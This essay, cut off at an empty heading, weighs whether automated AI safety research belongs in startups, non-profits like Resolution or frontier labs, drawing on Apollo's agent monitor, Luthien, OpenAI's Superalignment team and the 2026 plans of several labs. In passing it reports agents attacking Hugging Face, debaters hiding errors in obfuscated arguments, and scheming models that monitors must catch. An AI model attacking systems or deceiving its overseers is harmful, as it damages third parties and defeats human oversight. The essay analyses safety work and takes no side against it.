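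AI safety services already have some customers. Alice, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and monitors them in use, says its annual revenue is approaching $100 million and that it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers (Alice, 2026). That revenue includes its work tracking fraud and extremism online.

BlueDot's essay adds that most AI use happens outside the frontier companies, so much of the safety work could happen there too. It compares AI with card payments, which pass through a shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank. Nobody would try to prevent fraud only at the bank. Similarly, an agent's action may pass through several services before it has any effect, and each could check it. Mawby and Landes also think governments can more easily require a safety measure once companies can buy it.

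One commenter on Hobbhahn's post called this a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the added cost or lost performance a developer accepts to make a system safer. The tax is negative if the safer system is also worth more, for example because a business can trust it with more work. Investors would then have a financial reason to fund alignment.

Another commenter objected that if monitors make unreliable AI good enough to sell, they also make it more profitable to develop. Hobbhahn replied that monitors would probably make AI more useful to businesses but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. He answered the worry about capabilities better than the worry about profits, since a developer that sells more AI has more money to train its next model.

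### Why not leave it to ordinary companies?

Hobbhahn thinks mission-driven founders could create a market for AGI safety now that would otherwise take years to appear. Customers may be willing to pay for a product that does not exist yet, but somebody has to build it and show them why they need it. If safety can make money, people who care only about money might do this, and those with other motives could work on something else, but Hobbhahn thinks they would do it too late.

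BlueDot's essay makes the same point with Stripe, a payments company founded in 2010. Businesses had taken payments online since the 1990s, but Mawby and Landes say nobody had made it really easy for programmers before Stripe. They argue that if AI is advancing quickly, having a safety product six months earlier could matter a great deal.

Hobbhahn also thinks ordinary companies would struggle to build good products, because most people who understand AGI safety work at non-profits or frontier AI companies. The products have to address some dangers before they first occur, when there is no customer feedback to learn from. Founders need their own account of what could go wrong, and they need to keep working on those dangers when something else would pay better. He admits that even well-meaning founders may fail to keep that focus.

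His reply is strongest for dangers that customers do not yet recognise. It is weaker for leaks and deleted databases, where customers know what they want and an ordinary security company could learn whatever else it needs to know.

### Customers, shares and grantmakers

Manifund and BlueDot argue that revenue gives an organisation better feedback than grants do. Customers quickly notice whether a product helps and stop paying if it doesn't, while a grantmaker may decide once a year, based on a long argument about what people will need in future. Mawby and Landes think a research group can therefore work on the wrong problem for years as long as it persuades its funders. A company working on the wrong problem runs out of money, and other people can at least see that it has failed.

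This is an argument for charging customers, which a charity can also do. Manifund is itself a non-profit and pays for most of its work with a 5% fee on the donations that pass through its website. If donors stopped finding the site useful, Manifund would lose that income.

Only a company can offer its early employees shares, which may make them rich if it succeeds. It can also pay market salaries with less scrutiny than a charity, so it may attract good engineers who would not work for one. Successful founders and employees can fund other safety work. Manifund points out that AI safety already depends on such money, since donors like Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, made their fortunes from companies.

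A company can also approach many more funders. Charities in AI safety rely on a small number of grantmakers and suffer badly when one disappears. The FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022, had given about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, according to the 2026 post on for-profit safety. BlueDot's essay argues that a company with a good business case can just go to another investor. Manifund expects donations to AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of good grantmakers can grow as fast, whereas customers can decide which companies should expand.

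However, they can do this only for things they use and understand. A customer can tell whether a monitor interrupts her work too often, but she has little idea whether it would catch a scheming model.

### Work that does not suit a company

Hobbhahn's case for a company excludes almost all theoretical research, including work on the basic nature of agents and on mathematical limits to what AI can do. This research has no obvious buyers, so a company doing it would come under pressure to do something else. He says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center should probably stay non-profit. He says the same of most governance work, although some groups might earn money by advising companies or governments. Other research could make a modest profit but never grow enough to interest investors. It might suit a small consultancy, a non-profit or a loss-making division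 of a larger organisation.

Manifund's list overlaps with his. It includes public advocacy and research for publication, because everyone can use published results without paying. Manifund also says that a watchdog for AI companies probably shouldn't take their money.

These exclusions matter a good deal for automated research because they cover much of the conceptual work that people find hardest to check. A company could sell a pipeline that tests a customer's agents every night much more easily than it could sell an automated researcher's published argument that a whole approach to alignment will fail, even if the argument were more valuable.

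### What is a chance of growing tenfold worth?

Manifund sets the 59% tax advantage of donations against a company's better chance of growing. If becoming a company adds a 10% chance of growing to ten times the size, the expected size is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9,

or 90% more than before. The company comes out ahead, with 1.9 against 1.59. Manifund says that the chance of growth is worth "way more" than the deduction, but on these figures the company's advantage is only about 20%. It disappears if the added chance of growing tenfold is about 6.5% instead of 10%, and nobody has measured that chance.

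The calculation also assumes that the larger company still does the same kind of work. If a company spends all of its effort on safety if it stays small, but only a share *s* once it has grown, the expected amount of safety work is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 × *s*, or 0.9 + *s*.

| Share of the large company's effort spent on safety | Expected safety work, company | Expected safety work, charity |
|---|---|---|
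| 100% | 1.9 | 1.59 |
| 75% | 1.65 | 1.59 |
| 69% | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.59 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.59 |

The company has to keep more than about 69% of its effort on safety to do more safety work than the charity. If it keeps only 10% on safety, then after growing tenfold it does no more safety work than it did when it was small.

When Carol N and Austin (2026) posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Stewart, who works for the donor advisory group Longview, gave a reason to expect the share to fall. He argued that exceptional profits and exceptional social benefit each require an organisation to put that aim first, and that the two aims usually call for different choices. On this view, a company that grows tenfold has probably put profit first, and one that does a lot of good but makes only modest profits might as well have been a non-profit.

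Austin accepted that the most profitable companies are not always the most useful. But he thought successful founders should have money to spend on their next project without having to convince a grantmaker that the last one was valuable. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggested that founders should first build whatever sells, even if it does little for safety, then use the capital and staff to build a safer product a year later. In the calculation, this means accepting a low *s* at first in the hope of raising it later, when the company would already have investors and customers who like the first product.

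The calculation may also undervalue companies, because it compares a dollar given to a charity with a dollar of the same donor's money put into a company. Most venture investors would not otherwise have given their money to AI safety. If a company raises $5 million from such investors and spends half of it on safety, safety research gains $2.5 million that no tax deduction would have produced. The case for a company is therefore much stronger when it brings in new money than when it takes money from the usual donors.

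### Why Elicit, Apollo and Luthien changed form

Elicit began as a project of Ought, a research non-profit that wanted to use machine learning to help people reason well. In 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, and most of its staff moved there. Ought (2023) said this would let Elicit raise money and grow. Ought kept a stake in the company, which its board considered a good financial decision. The board members who decided on the sale, including Cotton-Barratt, had no conflicting interest in the new company. If Elicit returns profits to its investors, Ought may start work again.

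Elicit raised $9 million in a round led by the venture firm that later backed Apollo. Its product finds research papers and extracts and organises their information, and the company said in 2023 that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month. Manifund's 2026 essay still mentions Elicit as an example of a product that can charge its users. Elicit has reached people outside AI safety, including researchers at drug companies. Its effect on safety is less direct, because it helps biologists and capabilities researchers as readily as safety researchers.

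Apollo gave similar reasons in 2026. It cited growing demand for its work and said that safety research and tools were so far behind what was needed that the response had to be much larger. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. Apollo now sells Watcher, which monitors coding agents. Watcher Live checks each action as the agent works and can block it, for example if the agent is about to publish private code. Watcher Analyze lets a company examine what its agents did earlier.

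According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the company's monitor catches 93% of serious failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running an agent. For someone who uses agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, that would add $72 to $120 a day. These are the seller's own figures. Apollo offers a free version, and larger businesses can arrange an enterprise one.

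Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* says the company's monitoring research aims to "translate compute into scalable security", which is close to Leike's original idea about turning money into alignment progress. Apollo's researchers develop monitors, the product team puts them into use, and the researchers learn from the results and publish some of what they find. Apollo has also tested the monitoring systems that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own coding agents. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk* says the company is now moving from such tests towards evaluations inside AI companies. This is some evidence that a company can sell a product and still work on frontier risks, though it is too early to know whether Watcher helps against the scheming that Apollo set out to study.

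Luthien had more immediate reasons for choosing a for-profit company. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It was still waiting for the tax authorities to approve its charitable status, and it thought grants arrived too slowly given how fast the use of coding agents was growing. Its main product, Luthien Proxy, sits between Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the model behind it, records the traffic and enforces the user's rules. Luthien gives the software away and offers calls to help people set it up.

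By mid-2026 Dhyani had decided to leave the project. Claude Code and its competitors had added their own controls, which handled many of the same problems more conveniently. OpenAI and Anthropic had also improved their monitoring, and Anthropic had begun to restrict the use of its subscriptions through outside software, so Luthien could not promise customers that their accounts were safe. Dhyani concluded that a tool in that position had few good uses and that researchers would learn little from further work on it.

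Luthien had received the quick market feedback that supporters of for-profit companies promise. Dhyani thought the outcome was good for safety, because the AI developers were now running such controls themselves and learning from them. His co-founder Scott Wofford still runs the company and is looking for other uses for the software. Dhyani has gone back to the non-profit, where he is starting a research project on how people and AI systems might come to cooperate.

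## The case for an independent non-profit

Luthien's users could tell its founders that the software was inconvenient, but not whether it would help against a scheming AI, because they had none to test it on. People who prefer non-profits think this missing feedback matters more than slow fundraising.

Donors and customers both pull an organisation towards what they want. A research group that depends on donors will drift towards their views about what would do the most good, but donors usually want to improve the world. Customers mostly want to solve their own problems soon, and few care whether the purchase makes anybody else safer, so a company's founders are likely to end up further from their original aim than those of a non-profit.

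More money lets an organisation move faster, but the extra speed is worthless if it is moving in the wrong direction. In AI safety, it may even do harm if the work also speeds up capabilities research. On this view, founders should seek donations first and start a company only if the few donors who could afford the research turn them down.

Manifund and BlueDot give the usual reply, that customers notice failure sooner than donors do. A test for dangerous behaviour protects nobody if no developer uses it, and trying to sell it is one way to find out what developers will use. Defenders of non-profits answer that a failed charity normally just wastes money, while a safety company that stops prioritising safety may speed up dangerous AI. There are few cases to judge this by. In the discussion of *AI safety needs startups*, one participant named Anthropic as the strongest example of a safety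 company that now accelerates AI, but did not know of enough others to call it a pattern.

### Why giving up profits might build trust

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed a more general explanation of non-profits in 1980, which he called contract failure. A contract protects buyers who can tell whether the seller kept the bargain, but sometimes they can't. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, a law review article, gives the example of a donation for famine relief abroad. If a company took the money, its owners could keep most of it and the donor might never find out. A charity's managers aren't allowed to divide among themselves what they save by delivering less aid, so they have less reason to cut back on it.

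*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) discusses three kinds of work where this happens: services that one person pays for and another receives, public goods, and complex personal services. Published safety research is a public good because anyone can use it without paying. Most of the people it is meant to protect will never pay for it or read it.

*Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. It applies whenever the seller can cut corners after being paid, in ways the contract does not cover, even if the seller knows no more than the buyer. Some made-up numbers illustrate the reasoning.

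Suppose a founder sells safety tests. A thorough test costs her $60,000 to run and a careless one $20,000. Customers would pay $100,000 for a thorough test and $30,000 for a careless one, but they can't write a contract that distinguishes the two. If she charges $100,000 and runs a careless test, the damage to her reputation costs her $25,000.

If she owns a company, careless work earns her an extra $40,000. That is more than the $25,000 she would lose from the damage to her reputation, so she does careless work. Customers expect this and offer only $30,000, which leaves her $10,000. In a non-profit, she can't take the $40,000 home. She can spend it on perks such as a nicer office or more travel, which she values at half as much, or $20,000. That is less than the $25,000 she would lose, so she does thorough work and customers pay the full $100,000. The non-profit has $40,000 left over, which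 is worth $20,000 to her in perks, twice what she would have made from the company.

So even a completely selfish founder may choose a non-profit if customers care enough about quality. But if they would pay $50,000 for a careless test, the company would earn her $30,000 and she would choose that instead. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, adds that founders who care about quality can use the non-profit form to signal that they do.

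Glaeser and Shleifer also find that, in their model, unrestricted donations would go to non-profits even without a tax deduction, because a gift has more influence on what a non-profit does than on what a for-profit does. Bilodeau and Slivinski similarly find that a founder who wants a public good to exist attracts more voluntary contributions by giving up the right to distribute profits.

### Where the theory stops helping

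The founder in the example knows how to test thoroughly and only has to decide whether to bother, but safety researchers often don't know whether their methods work. Giving up profits removes one reason to cheat, but it does not make anyone better at judging a theory of alignment, which donors find as hard as customers do. It also does not prevent the honest mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. A charity's leaders may still exaggerate their results to gain high salaries, a bigger staff or a good reputation.

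Legal scholars dispute parts of the theory too. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure explains why donors choose non-profits but confuses the analysis of non-profits that serve customers. If so, the theory supports a charity funded by donations better than one that sells evaluations. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and objects to comparing what non-profit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. The objection is worth taking seriously because a manager who gains less from cheating may also lose less if caught. Tax law also complicates the evidence. Glaeser doubts that America's non-profit sector would be so large if donations were not deductible.

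A donor choosing between a charity and a company that propose the same research therefore has some reason to prefer the charity, but no more reason to believe the charity's conclusions than the company's.

### Resolution's plan

In June 2026, researchers from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a small research group, founded Sequent, a non-profit to work on alignment theory with heavy use of automation. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend had just founded a company called Sequent, as *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains.

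Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was the Institute's chief scientist and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He and Jacob Pfau, another founder, also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so they know the objections to automated alignment well. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn.

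Developers can watch a model behave well in training and in tests. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that it will also do so on long tasks in the outside world, where nobody controls the conditions. Irving gave an example of good behaviour failing to carry over in an interview that Tom Reed recorded on 29 June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. His team had trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but would write horribly racist poems.

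Resolution hopes to find two kinds of reasons: a better scientific understanding of how training produces a model's behaviour, and an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms, but Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks. It aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then move real training closer to those assumptions. The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to work.

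Theory can also expose a method's weaknesses. When Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. The organisers fixed several flaws in the rules but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and lost. Irving says this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, is easy to model mathematically, but nobody has a good solution. He expects it could affect any form of scalable oversight.

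### Using theory to check the machines

Resolution thinks theory makes more automation possible because proofs help show which automated research is real progress. A model can produce many promising conjectures, and checking a proof is usually much easier than deciding what an experiment implies about superintelligence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving adds that models are already better at tasks with checkable answers, so automation could speed up theoretical work more than experimental work.

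He gives an example of a question such a team might study. Developers train a model on text, have it generate more data, train it on those data and repeat, with thousands of variations. A theorist would reduce this process to a simple mathematical model and see whether it reproduces known oddities such as subliminal learning, in which a model with a preference for owls passes it on to another model through lists of numbers. If the mathematical model does reproduce them, researchers can use it to explore which training methods preserve good behaviour. People would spend their time on the definitions, while machines would expand the conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments.

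But the definitions may be the hardest part. A correct proof about a badly chosen model is no use for understanding a real AI system. Resolution accepts that its proofs will describe toy versions of the problem, and wants experiments as a second check. The experiments add little if an agent misunderstood the question at the start and built the same mistake into both the theorem and the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of shared error.

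The founders' plans for the first stage are fairly ordinary. They want to write instructions for coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, have a model check its work against another company's model, and build up research gradually, with people and machines taking turns. They also want to record how experienced researchers choose problems, so that models can learn some of their judgement. These plans are closer to Hobbhahn's pipelines than to a machine that runs a research programme by itself.

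### Why it wants to be large

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It has a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors report to Irving but each choose their own topics, hire their own people and keep their own culture. He lists the main initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the patterns of traits that models pick up from human text), agent foundations and philosophy.

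The founders give several reasons for putting all this in one organisation. Progress in one area may fill a gap in another. For example, a debate method might be safe if both AI debaters used their best strategies, but ordinary training might never produce those strategies. Specialists in learning theory could help determine whether it would. Separate groups might also exchange ideas too rarely. If they did so every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only about six chances to learn from each other.

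One large organisation can also share the cost of security. Resolution expects developers to withhold some of their strongest models from the public for long periods, and to demand good security from any outsider who uses them. A group of six people would struggle to provide it. The founders also thought a single large non-profit could raise money more easily than several small ones.

A new team shows how much freedom the federated structure allows. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he and four others would continue the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work on the nature of minds and agents, which Hobbhahn had said was unsuitable for a company. Their projects include better foundations for game theory and research on how agents come to trust each other. Gillen isn't sure that AI will speed up this work much. He had also worried that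 Resolution's automation research might improve AI capabilities, though his best guess is that Resolution will stick to making good use of existing models. He says that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else Resolution does.

### Why it stays outside AI companies

Joining an AI company would have given Irving's group access to the strongest models and a closer view of how developers train them. Resolution gives two reasons for staying independent. The first is that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental, and researchers who join with other plans get drawn into urgent work on current models. Irving thinks habit explains much of this, because experiments have worked so well for the companies that they find it hard to try anything else.

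The other reason is that "we might need to yell". If Resolution finds only obstacles to alignment, it can say so more loudly from outside. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that this had sounded too much like a last resort, and that he wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them. He points out that complexity theorists celebrate such results. Some of their best-known theorems show why families of methods cannot settle P versus NP, the field's most famous open problem.

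The incentive argument for a non-profit seems most persuasive here. A company that sells monitors loses customers if it proves that monitors of that type will fail, and its investors may lose their money, whereas a charity can report the same result as an achievement. People at AI companies also see some value in this independence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new group in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, and wrote that its independence would let it raise the alarm if frontier companies did something dangerous. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, the research fund that Irving's former team ran at the Institute, and said that no single organisation could make AGI safe.

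Irving also argues that one more safety researcher adds less at an AI company than at a non-profit or in government, because AI companies already employ many. He thinks many of them should leave, though he accepts that it would probably be bad if they all went to governments at once.

### Money

Resolution at first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient, a philanthropic organisation, granted it $160 million on its own. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

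The sum is slightly more than the $150 million that Goodfire raised from investors, so a non-profit can sometimes match a company's speed and scale. But few founders have reputations like Irving's and Murfet's, and one grant does not show that donors would do the same for a less famous team.

Resolution's *Research Engineer* advert on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists in-person salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, depending on seniority. These salaries weaken the claim that companies can always outbid charities for engineers, although Resolution says it can't match the shares that frontier companies offer. They also show that people can earn a lot at a non-profit without receiving any of its profits.

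To estimate roughly how long the money might last, suppose average pay is $450,000, about what a senior engineer earns there, and every employee uses agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, which costs about $528,000 a year per person.

| Staff | Pay per year | Agents per year | Total per year | Years on $108 million | Years on $160 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $18 million | $21 million | $39 million | 2.8 | 4.1 |
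| 60 | $27 million | $32 million | $59 million | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 80 | $36 million | $42 million | $78 million | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The real figures will differ because office staff earn less and probably need fewer agents, and because the table leaves out security, offices and the graphics processors for experiments. Resolution may also reach the larger sizes in the table early, since the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* advert describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months. Even so, the table suggests why the founders want to be ready to raise at least ten times their original target if the automation works.

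Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, so Resolution is independent of AI companies but not of its donor. According to the grant announcement, the money is also for finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard, which gives Resolution some protection if the results are bad. Resolution wants a mixture of funders later, and expects a lot of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If it raises money from them, it will have donors whose wealth depends on companies it may have to criticise.

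### Researchers, models and time

Resolution concedes that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. The field has too few people who could help to found a new organisation, and Resolution wants to hire the same ones. At its launch it had no plans to take on people who still needed much mentoring, though Gillen's team intends to hire interns and junior researchers later. Resolution has set aside a small part of its grant to fund outside research and shared infrastructure, and says it will encourage donors to support smaller groups. This may help with those groups' budgets, but it won't replace senior researchers who leave.

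Access to models is also uncertain. A developer may refuse to share its strongest system even with a group that has good security, or may not be free to decide. Tom Reed suggested to Irving that research on personas might be easier inside a company, since it concerns what heavy training does to a model's character. Irving replied that several of the important results came from small open models, and that the subject suits a mixture of theory and modest experiments. His answer is reasonable for early work, but a finding from a small model may not hold for a system that outsiders have never examined, and Resolution would need a developer's help to find out.

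The founders' greatest worry is that automation may not work soon enough, even if the AI systems are trying to help. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says that superintelligence could well arrive in two to three years. He hopes that alignment theory still has easy discoveries left, because so few people have looked for them, and that the right definitions might need only fairly shallow mathematics. In that case, a good team could make progress in six months or a year. If the subject instead needs decades of deep theory, automation would have to shorten that time enormously.

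Gillen is more pessimistic. He thinks most AI safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying it should generally take priority over technical research. Irving also wants developers to slow down now. If Resolution can prove that a leading alignment method fails, that would strengthen the case for a delay, even if Resolution has no alternative.

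## The case for leaving the work to frontier AI companies

If Resolution proves that an alignment method cannot work, AI companies would still decide whether to stop using it. They train the models, control the computing power and choose what to release. Some people therefore conclude that these companies should do automated safety research, and that researchers who want to contribute should join a company's safety team.

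### What is easier from inside

Researchers at an AI company can use a new model before the public can. This helps automated research because the newest model may be both the most important one to study and the best research assistant. Outsiders have to wait for its release, and by then the company may already be training the next one.

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team say that they also know how the company made its models. If a model starts lying about its test results, outsiders can show that it lies, but insiders can also look for the stage of training where the lying began and train another copy without that stage. In related work, DeepMind's researchers have studied how the later stages of training affect Gemini's safety.

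Frontier companies can also retrain models that nobody else has. In August 2026 Anthropic had one of its weaker models look for ways to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. Negative results can be just as useful. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a method its agents had found on small open models produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. An outside group that couldn't run this test might have gone on believing the method worked.

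Finally, insiders can put their results into use, whereas outsiders can publish a better method but cannot install it. Google has equipped Gemini with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call this a complex change because it affected many parts of Google's software. Their team also works with Google's security staff on monitors for the agents Google uses internally.

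These advantages are real, but a safety team has to compete for them with the rest of the company. OpenAI's first attempt to automate alignment research shows how that can go wrong.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of computing to align superintelligence step by step. The team planned to develop scalable oversight and automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside models. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Leike told AXRP that the deadline was mid-2027.

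OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" made this a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more compute. The company also did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

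The table shows how much the difference matters. It gives the team's share of OpenAI's total computing, assuming that the total doubles every year from its 2023 level.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

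Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more graphics processors. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

All the sources were anonymous, and if the pledge gave OpenAI until the fourth year to provide the computing, the company was not yet late when it closed the team after ten months. It might also have counted other teams' computing, since the announcement had said they would contribute. But this is a weak defence, because a promise that nobody can check until the fourth year does little for a team that needs processors in the first year.

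In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems then got worse, though another said they had existed from the start. The sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more computing power.

He and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

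Leike moved to Anthropic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists him as the leader of one of Anthropic's alignment teams. The review found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI.

### What the companies said in 2026

OpenAI now aims to build a general automated AI researcher, whereas in 2023 its goal was an automated alignment researcher. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was pursuing automated research partly because such research could help solve alignment, but that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Under the new plan, safety benefits only to the extent that OpenAI assigns the general researcher to safety work.

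Anthropic said in April that automating alignment research could help people find ways to oversee models smarter than themselves, besides helping safety research keep pace. In August it added that it might want Claude to align Claude's stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people. Anthropic thinks automating the later, alignment-focused stages of training could soon become practical, and it plans more work on this with full-scale models.

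Google DeepMind's July summary sets no target for an automated alignment researcher, though Arb Research lists a DeepMind engineering team for automated alignment research. The summary describes separate tools. Some agents compare two versions of a model to show researchers how a new technique has changed its behaviour. Another system, Gram, automatically tests whether a model will sabotage its users' work and, if it does, looks for the cause. Both are closer to pipeline automation than to research automation.

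### How much goes to safety

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week may not be typical, and the figure depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Anthropic also uses computing to serve customers, so safety research probably takes a smaller share of the total.

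OpenAI's September report and DeepMind's July summary give no such share. OpenAI did say in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure covers monitoring AI systems at work, so it doesn't measure how much the company spends on research. Arb Research estimated the safety teams' share of staff at five large AI companies, with figures ranging from under 1% to under 5%. It used only public information and warned that its numbers could be off by an unknown amount.

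The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety research that outsiders can inspect. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company moves computing from customers to safety research early, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

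Those numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, so a regulator cannot use them to decide what share to require. Gan also found, more usefully, that a company loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capabilities. Automated safety research may well be an exception, since the same agents can do both safety and capabilities research.

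### Thibodeau's case for working outside

In April 2025, readers of Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* discussed whether an outside organisation could do much. One of them, Jacques Thibodeau, was trying to raise money for an organisation that would automate alignment research, and another asked whether he would achieve more by pursuing the same ideas at a major AI company.

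Thibodeau replied that people rarely ask this about interpretability or evaluation, where several outside groups already exist. He thought there should be some outside groups even if the companies do useful work. His organisation could help independent researchers automate their own projects, which he did not expect the companies to do as readily. He also liked the idea of doing this work in an organisation that was not training a frontier model.

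The other reader thought automation differed from interpretability or evaluation because progress depends so much on frontier models, computing and tools. People who wanted to work on it might do better to apply to a company's safety team first.

Thibodeau answered that plenty of people already wanted those jobs. Grantmakers, governments and cloud providers could supply several million dollars' worth of computing, and outsiders got new models early enough. He thought the main obstacle was building the software that lets agents do research, which might take more than two years. With good enough software, he thought, outsiders' automated researchers could be better than the companies' own, despite running on weaker models.

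The two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 partly support him. Both came from its fellows programme, which mentors researchers and pays for their computing, and the agents worked mostly on small open models. An outside group could afford the April experiment, which cost about $18,000, not much more than the roughly $15,000 a month that Anthropic provides for fellows' computing. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes 80 graphics processors that the non-profit lets safety researchers use for free, because many people outside industry cannot afford to work with large models.

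His hopes for better software seem less well founded. Anthropic's agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed workflow, so an elaborate system built for one model could hold back the next. An outsider also could not have paid to test the resulting methods on Anthropic's own models. Outsiders can search for methods cheaply, but they need a company's help to find out whether those methods work on the systems that matter most.

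DeepMind's team already shares work with outside researchers in roughly this way. Farquhar and Shah say they often have ideas that gain little from being pursued inside a company, and that outsiders may be better placed to pursue them. The team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. This arrangement suits projects that interest the company, but it is less reliable for a researcher who suspects the company's main method will fail.

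### Competition for time and computing

A company that stops to study a safety problem may fall behind a rival that does not. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. His call for rules suggests that he does not expect each company's own judgement to be enough.

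Restricting work on one model does not necessarily leave more computing for safety research. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's September report, the processors assigned to a type of training experiment on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI comments that computing will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive.

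The same report shows that a company can change course quickly. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Until early August, most of the processors in the Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. An outside group could only have recommended these changes. However, OpenAI acted after an attack, and much safety research aims to prevent the first serious failure.

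### Too few approaches

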